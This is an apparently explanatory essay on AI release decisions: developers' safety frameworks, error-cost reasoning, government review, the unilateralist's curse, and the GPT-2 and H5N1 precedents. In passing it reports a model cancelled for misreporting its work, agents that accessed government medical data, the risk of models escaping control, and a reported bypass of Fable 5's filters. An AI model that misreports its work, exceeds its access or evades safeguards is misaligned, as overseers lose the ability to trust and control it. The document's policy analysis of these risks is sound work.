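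The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, which someone might have feared from the models' high scores on written biology tests. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, and even less about the models of late 2026. Models went from beginner-level hacking tasks to taking over a simulated network in about two years, and nobody can assume that their biological abilities haven't improved too. Nobody has shown a large effect or ruled one out, so critics and defenders of biological filters each have a fair point.

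Anthropic had already chosen between those positions in October 2024, when its policy began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. A trial that found no significant effect would not have met that standard. Anthropic strengthened its biological protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to keep or improve its strengthened biological protections.

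The error-cost rule shows why this can be reasonable. Here the choice is whether to filter biology requests, so C is the cost of unnecessary filters. If the filters block $10 million of honest work a year and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, they are worth having whenever the model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 100,000. No trial with 153 people could show that the increase is smaller than that.

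With a large enough L, this reasoning would justify any filter, whatever the evidence. The answer is to keep checking C. If the filters blocked $10 billion of medical research a year, the cut-off would rise to about 1 percent, and trials like this one would matter much more.

### What the developers' rules require

Developers have written some of these judgements into their safety frameworks, mostly as risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a specified response.

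Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, none of which covers hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. The fourth covers the automation of research, including AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress.

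Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that, at each threshold, every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations itself if its rivals do not. The first version of the policy was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

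When a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. In a close race with a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

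Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Acting on a forecast is cautious because the company does not wait for proof. But meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. When it paused the general release of new models later that month, it was using its discretion, as it had with Mythos.

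OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking and sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance that safeguards must reach, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

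In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. So even at the highest threshold, OpenAI adds protection but does not automatically withhold the model.

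*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Google DeepMind's framework covered hacking, but for most dangers it had only one threshold, which it associated with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. The framework calls for safety cases, so the developer has to argue that a model is safe enough, but outsiders can't tell what would count as safe enough.

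The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess hacking among other risks, set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead only if a model meets them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the criteria must include a safety margin because a model may improve after the assessment, tests may fail to bring out its full ability, and users may get round its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add protections, stop the release or recall the model, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

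### Whether these rules would have decided the Mythos case

Anthropic's policy left the Mythos decision open, as the company acknowledged at the time. Five days before the announcement, the company had amended the policy to make clearer that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even when no rule required it to. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification readers had asked for.

The table shows what each set of rules would probably have meant for Mythos in April 2026.

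| Rules | Threshold for hacking | What crossing it requires | Likely effect on Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | None | Nothing | None, so the company used its discretion |
| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | No general release until safeguards were ready |
| Google DeepMind's framework | One level | A safety case that the company accepts | No general release until it accepted a safety case |
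| EU Code of Practice | Set by each developer | Risk within the developer's own criteria, with a margin | Depends on the criteria |

Mythos would almost certainly have counted as High under OpenAI's rules, and arguably as Critical, since it had taken full control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic's new safeguards were not ready in April, so OpenAI's rules would have led to much the same result as Anthropic's discretion, but outsiders would also have known what condition had to be met to end the restriction.

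None of these rules would have settled the harder question of how good the safeguards had to be. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Critics and supporters of the restriction could both accept OpenAI's rule and still disagree, with critics arguing that ordinary filters would have made Mythos safe enough in April and supporters arguing that even Fable 5's filters in June were too weak.

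Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a company has followed its own rules. Anthropic's policy required it to publish an analysis of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, but its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this earlier access should have counted as public deployment, a term the policy did not define. The lapse, if it was one, probably did little harm. But if the term is left undefined, a company can decide afterwards when its duties began.

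### Limits stated as numbers

Older industries often state the risk they will accept as a probability. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. For nuclear plants in Britain, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

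Stelling and colleagues found no AI company that stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity, though some had defined severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk's company xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These definitions specify roughly how large L must be, but not the probability of such harm that the company would accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses probability, but mostly in words. It rates one kind of hidden misconduct as "very unlikely" and one route to it as "somewhat unlikely". Bell, whose cut-off is 1 percent, can't tell from those words whether to object.

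The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 34 percent on a list of 65 criteria, with Anthropic's the highest. The review predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and some of the reviewers had helped design the standard they were applying. The reviewers scored written commitments, which can differ a good deal from conduct. But a low score does mean that outsiders can't use the framework to predict what the company will do.

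Copying aviation's figure would not help much. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers don't establish such a rate by watching one aircraft. They calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and their backups, and a language model has no comparable parts. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a safety case can create a false sense of safety when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Anthropic defends its vaguer standard by arguing that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests and protections future models will need. That is a fair reason not to fix every test years ahead, but a company could still state, before each release, what failure rate it would accept from its filters.

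The British nuclear limits suggest another approach. When a plant's risk falls between the two limits, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator has to show that it has taken every precaution whose cost is not out of proportion to the benefit. It doesn't have to prove that the plant is safe beyond doubt, and its critics don't have to prove that the plant is dangerous.

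Mythos would fit this band well. Most experts thought the danger was real but disagreed about its size, and a restricted release was clearly feasible because Anthropic had partners ready to use the model. The rule would have supported a restriction in April and required Anthropic to reconsider it once filters were available. It would also have raised the question of whether a wider programme, with more researchers and hospital suppliers, was feasible from the start.

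## Who should make the decision

The day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson wrote in the online publication Transformer that the company seemed to have made the right call, but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. Some of Jackson's reasons were specific to OpenAI, such as the weeks it took to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. But the main argument applies to any developer. A company profits from having the best model on the market, and its rivals may use any delay to get ahead.

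The argument against leaving the decision to OpenAI is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if OpenAI's decisions were always right. OpenAI has a stake in the outcome, and judges aren't allowed to hear cases about companies they own, however fair the judges are. The people whom a bad release would harm also can't see OpenAI's evidence or replace its managers.

The experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre wanted different remedies. Fazl Barez wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis wanted regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies". Outside inspectors could meet much of Barez's demand even if they had no power to stop anything, but Newman-Griffis's would require a law.

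The strongest argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their models best and can act within hours. Their mistakes also affect only their own models, unlike a regulator's, which can affect everyone's. One reader of Jackson's article replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release something it had created. That is true in that nobody proposes forcing a company to sell a model. Jackson's complaint would matter most if OpenAI had seen the same test results and released the model anyway.

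None of the main proposals for outside review would let an outsider overturn a developer's decision to withhold a model. They would therefore do little to help people who think developers hold back too much, such as Gary McGraw, who thought Anthropic should have released Mythos.

### Whether withholding is good for business

Many people suspect that companies withhold models for their own benefit. *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to release"), a Chinese business article (刘, 2026), describes a public view that the companies' warnings are boastful marketing. A company that withholds a model might want publicity, time to find more computers, or a reputation for safety, and different evidence would support each motive.

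The charge that a company held back a model for publicity is weak for GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want a model that misreports its work. OpenAI also cancelled the launch the day before its developer event, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety. The charge is stronger for Mythos, because customers might want a model that finds thousands of software flaws, and Anthropic was advertising an ability it could later sell. Internal messages about the expected publicity would support the charge, but a rise in the company's value does not, because it shows only that investors liked the news.

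If Anthropic held Mythos back because it was short of computers, it should release the model once it has enough, whatever the state of its filters. If it was worried about misuse, it should wait for the filters even if it has computers to spare. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new filters two months after announcing Mythos, which fits its stated concern about misuse. But it could also have added computers in those two months, so outsiders would need to know its spare capacity in April and June to tell which explanation is right.

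Anthropic openly seeks a reputation for safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals copy them to compete. He asks people who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Anthropic is supposed to benefit from restraint under this strategy, so evidence that it did doesn't discredit the restraint. Evidence that the company gained the reputation without giving anything up would be more damaging, for example if the withheld model was no better than those already on sale. Tests of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute make that unlikely.

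Mowshowitz (2026) instead objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, so Anthropic has to race for that position and pushes others to race too. If Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, having others copy them does little to make up for the extra speed.

A company could answer much of the suspicion by announcing a hold together with the conditions for ending it. The company would then find it harder to change those conditions later to suit its finances. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before a general release, but it did not say how good they had to be.

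Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei disclosed Anthropic's latest delays less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A newly listed company has good reason to look responsible, but also to show rapid growth, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

### The interests of everyone else

Outsiders have interests too. In the argument over Mythos, some security companies could sell protection against the danger they described, and others wanted access to the model themselves.

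People who oppose government control can have conflicts as well. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all and discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board. Amazon sells access to AI models, has invested in Anthropic, and reported the bypass that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, so it is hard to say whether this conflict would bias the article for or against intervention.

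Governments can gain from reviewing models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government secure early access for trusted partners, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) has a central role in the framework. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has a use for a powerful hacking model that few others have.

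Everyone who knows enough to judge a release has such interests, which is a reason to involve several parties. How well that works depends on whether any one of them can act alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem with letting each person decide alone. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, the step happens if the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. That person's estimate of its value is often too high, so the group will act too often even if every member is careful and well-meaning.

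Suppose five developers have similar models that would do more harm than good if released. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

**1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent.**

Amodei argues for legislation on similar grounds, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The unilateralist's curse is a worse problem because it takes only an honest mistake by one company, not a defection.

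The same arithmetic counts against giving many bodies a veto. Suppose a model is safe, and five bodies can each block it: the developer's board, a testing agency, an intelligence service, a licensed evaluator and a court. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging the model dangerous, the chance that at least one will block it is 67 percent.

A majority vote among the five would do much better, because at least three would have to be wrong at once. That happens about 6 percent of the time, whether the mistake is to release a harmful model or to block a safe one. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but if they rely on the same test, it may mislead them all. If they always err together, the chance of a mistake is 20 percent under every rule.

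Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member of such a group should give some weight to what the others would decide. If only one developer thinks this kind of model is safe, it should suspect that it has missed something. Rivals can't easily follow this advice, because they rarely see each other's full test results and can't tell whether a competitor is holding back a model because of safety concerns or because it isn't ready.

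Giving a second party a veto over releases reduces the chance that a harmful model is released but raises the chance that a safe one is held back. Suppose a developer and a government agency each misjudge 20 percent of harmful models and 20 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either decided alone, both error rates would be 20 percent. If both had to approve a release, 4 percent of harmful models would be released and 36 percent of safe models would be held back.

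Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. Ames and Bell, the experts in the earlier example, both put the chance that a model is harmful at 5 percent and the cost of withholding a safe one at $100 million. Ames thinks releasing a harmful one would cost $900 million, and Bell thinks it would cost $9.9 billion. The table shows the average cost of mistakes per model, in millions of dollars.

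| Who decides | Cost to Ames | Cost to Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 28 | 118 |
| Developer and agency, each with a veto | 36 | 54 |

Ames would leave the decision to the developer, and Bell would also give the agency a veto. They have the same opinion of the developer and the agency, so they disagree about who should decide only because they disagree about how bad a harmful release would be. Jackson's argument is different because it would apply even if the veto prevented no harm.

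### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as an employee. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and the company has since begun working with some. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do the same, so that evaluators can judge whether each company's precautions are adequate and check that they work as described.

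This could give Barez much of what he asked for. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen what GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, what standard the company set, and whether anyone pressed for a lower one. But the developer still makes the decision, and an embedded evaluator can only report a bad one.

Evaluators also have to be independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals published in June. If developers choose their own evaluators, they may pick whoever asks the least of them. Anthropic suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that the industry could pay the evaluators from a common fund.

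Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that left out most of these protections. Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard, and that the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, which is almost exactly the problem Anthropic had described four months earlier.

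### A preview for the government

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government before launching it in June, and officials asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI started with a small group of partners and shared their names with the government.

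The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the government had cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The restriction lasted about two weeks, compared with almost three for Fable 5, and didn't take the model away from customers who already relied on it.

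CAISI is well placed to measure hazards because developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless objected to this sort of control as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including cyber defenders, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A two-week delay is a small loss for them, but the loss grows if every model is delayed.

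The review is formally voluntary, and the June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description is fair, because the government had forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 less than two weeks before it asked OpenAI to wait, which gave OpenAI good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

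Outsiders also can't read the rules. Fortune reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the review framework, including its thresholds and its list of trusted partners. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, through a process that may be classified.

A government can reasonably keep its tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones. But that doesn't justify hiding what happens to a model that fails, or how a company can appeal. A secret government review takes the decision away from the company, but the public still can't check the reasoning, just as it couldn't when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

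### A legal power to block releases

In June, Anthropic argued that government should ultimately have a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It set out options for Congress, which could let an agency fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and could give developers a fast appeal to a court.

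Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding by the developer or its evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect developers from a hostile official. It would also make the evaluator's judgement decisive in most disputes, so the rules on choosing and paying evaluators would matter even more.

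Anthropic published these proposals two days before the government imposed export controls on its own models. The October draft looks like a response to that experience. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
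- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, an evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To suspend the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend it.

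The reported Fable 5 bypass would almost certainly not have met this test, since other public models could produce the same results. Mythos might not have met it either. The thresholds mirror those in California's SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. If the federal bill did the same, a model that caused $100 million of harm a month through many small attacks, as Holt expected in the first example, would not qualify.

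A court has advantages. Judges don't work for the president, they hear both sides, and they usually explain their decisions in public. But the draft told the judge to decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would have to count C, the harm from needless withholding, but not L, the damage from a harmful release. Commerce could still raise L when it argued that the model was dangerous, so the omission would make a blocking order less likely but would not rule one out.

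Courts can also be slow. Anthropic's June proposals would address this by letting the agency impose a temporary order that lapses if a court does not uphold it within a set period. That would suit a case like Fable 5, where the argument for stopping the model first held for only a few days.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

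### Amodei's principles and their critics

Amodei's November essay was more open to government power than the draft. Stanton lists his five principles for legislation:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model.
- Embedded evaluators have roughly the access of employees.
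- A waiting period limits the use of new models to build their successors.
- Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block releases, internal use and even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants this done through a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also thinks that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on the last two points.

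The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, supports the first three principles and the power to block. In its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still rather have a government make those calls than companies that weigh the public's risks against their own profits. This seems right to me as far as it goes. A good process can't make Ames and Bell agree, but it can make an official give reasons and let the developer challenge them.

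Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about pace. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without stopping development. The AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to seek one. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Someone who accepts this view may support a power to block releases and still think it deals with a small part of the danger.

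### Whether review favours large companies

Any review costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. A $10 million review equals 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million. When Amodei first called for the government to have the power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

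Anthropic's June proposals partly address this. They cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up would be exempt, but so would a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, even one that published the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability. That would close the gap, but it would also bring small companies back under the rules.

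The charge is more convincing against the government's secret framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know the thresholds can plan their launches around them, but others may learn of them only after they have spent the money. Publishing the thresholds would remove this advantage without weakening security much. It would also help make the process more predictable, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* demands.

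### What is in force in December 2026

The day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

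The table shows where each arrangement stands in the United States.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | The default |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, with outsiders watching | Voluntary; begun at Anthropic |
| Government preview | The developer on paper, often the government in practice | Operating under a voluntary framework |
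| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Existing power, used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |
| Dedicated power to block | A government agency | Proposed |
| Court order at an agency's request | A federal judge | Proposed |

The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. This power covers only the European market, so the Commission could not use it to keep a model from users elsewhere.

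In Congress, the main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. Hashim considers it much stronger, partly because it sets standards for evaluators, though Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's own proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

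Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on safety because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

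## What past cases and forecasting studies show

Experts disagree partly about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April 2026. That can't be tested, but experts had similar arguments about a language model in 2019 and about two bird flu papers in 2011. Enough time has passed to compare what they expected with what happened.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could extend a sentence or two into a page of fairly coherent prose, which earlier models could not do. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but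 hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the authors.

Reactions differed by profession, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many machine-learning researchers saw a bid for publicity that would damage the field's openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm, even if this model was not especially risky.

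Some people who took the danger of GPT-2 seriously still leaned towards releasing it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, had warned that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that drowned out everyone else. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he set out a case for releasing the model but did not claim to settle the question.

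Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse but wrong to withhold the model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, because only the deceptive ones become less dangerous when people know about them. People who know about Photoshop, for example, are hard to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against fake text was to make the technology as familiar as possible.

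Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people can't treat all written language with suspicion, because they rely on it for almost everything they tell one another. Zelikman was most worried about fake public support, where thousands of short comments appear to come from different people. Zhang's defence is weak against this, because a reader who knows that many comments are fake still can't tell which ones.

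Their practical proposals were more alike than their titles suggest. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. Zelikman would have given the full model to some non-profit institutions under contract, and expected a public copy to appear within a few months whatever OpenAI did.

Another critic, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the restriction hurt students and researchers with few resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted OpenAI to at least give academics full access. It also objected to the comparison with responsible disclosure in computer security. That comparison is indeed weak, because a software company can use a delay to write a patch, but no patch could protect readers from fake news.

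### How the staged release turned out

In May, OpenAI began publishing larger versions in steps, so that people could study each one before the next came out. It shared the biggest versions early with selected partners. One partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four model sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

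| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not stated |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it scored only 0.19 points above the version already public. The weakness of this marginal argument, which also showed up with later hacking models, is that a developer's own releases raise the baseline. The full model scored 0.84 points above the May version, but by November OpenAI was comparing it with the version it had released in August.

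Outsiders replicated GPT-2 quickly, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had built a full-size version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published it in late August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large models were the best tools for detecting fake text. OpenAI partly conceded this in November, when it gave better detection as a reason for publishing the full model.

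The restriction did influence some developers. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish the copy against OpenAI's wishes, but decided not to after talking to the company and others. His restraint made little difference to access once the Brown students had published their own copy, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

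OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), covered its own search for misuse of GPT-2 and its partners' research. In November, nine months after announcing the model, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it. The hazard was still real, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

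This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a full-size copy had been public for only about the last ten weeks of those nine months, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. An intelligence service planning a propaganda campaign will not discuss it on a public forum the way a spammer might.

The years since 2019 are a better test, and GPT-2 has caused no known disaster. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision. Clark still thought that well-founded predictions about AI risks would come true eventually, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity. Clark called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. By then, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for around $20.

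The critics were right about replication, and OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2. But the delay did little harm, because the public had smaller versions throughout and waited nine months for the largest. Under the error-cost rule, even a small chance of serious harm could justify such a delay. The rule gives weaker support to a restriction that keeps a valuable tool from people who need it, as critics said the Mythos restriction did.

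### The bird flu papers

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should print the results. In December the board unanimously advised them to publish the main findings but leave out details that would help someone reproduce the viruses. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also supported publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some further clarifications, but only by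 12 votes to 6.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. Several things had changed since December:

- The authors had clarified their results. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.
- The board saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, which suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
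- It received a classified security briefing.
- It gave more weight to international cooperation, because other countries might resent the United States for withholding information that could protect them.

The experiments had not changed, and the board still thought both papers could be misused. There was still no workable way to share the sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate need for them. The board's December advice would have worked much better with such a system. Without one, its choice in March was close to publishing everything or nothing, and such choices tend to divide people who could have agreed on restricted access.

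The 12 and the 6 had read the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations. The table shows how they judged Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon use it to do harm? | Probably not, since the altered viruses did not seem both airborne and highly lethal | Yes, since they seemed airborne and about as dangerous as the original virus |
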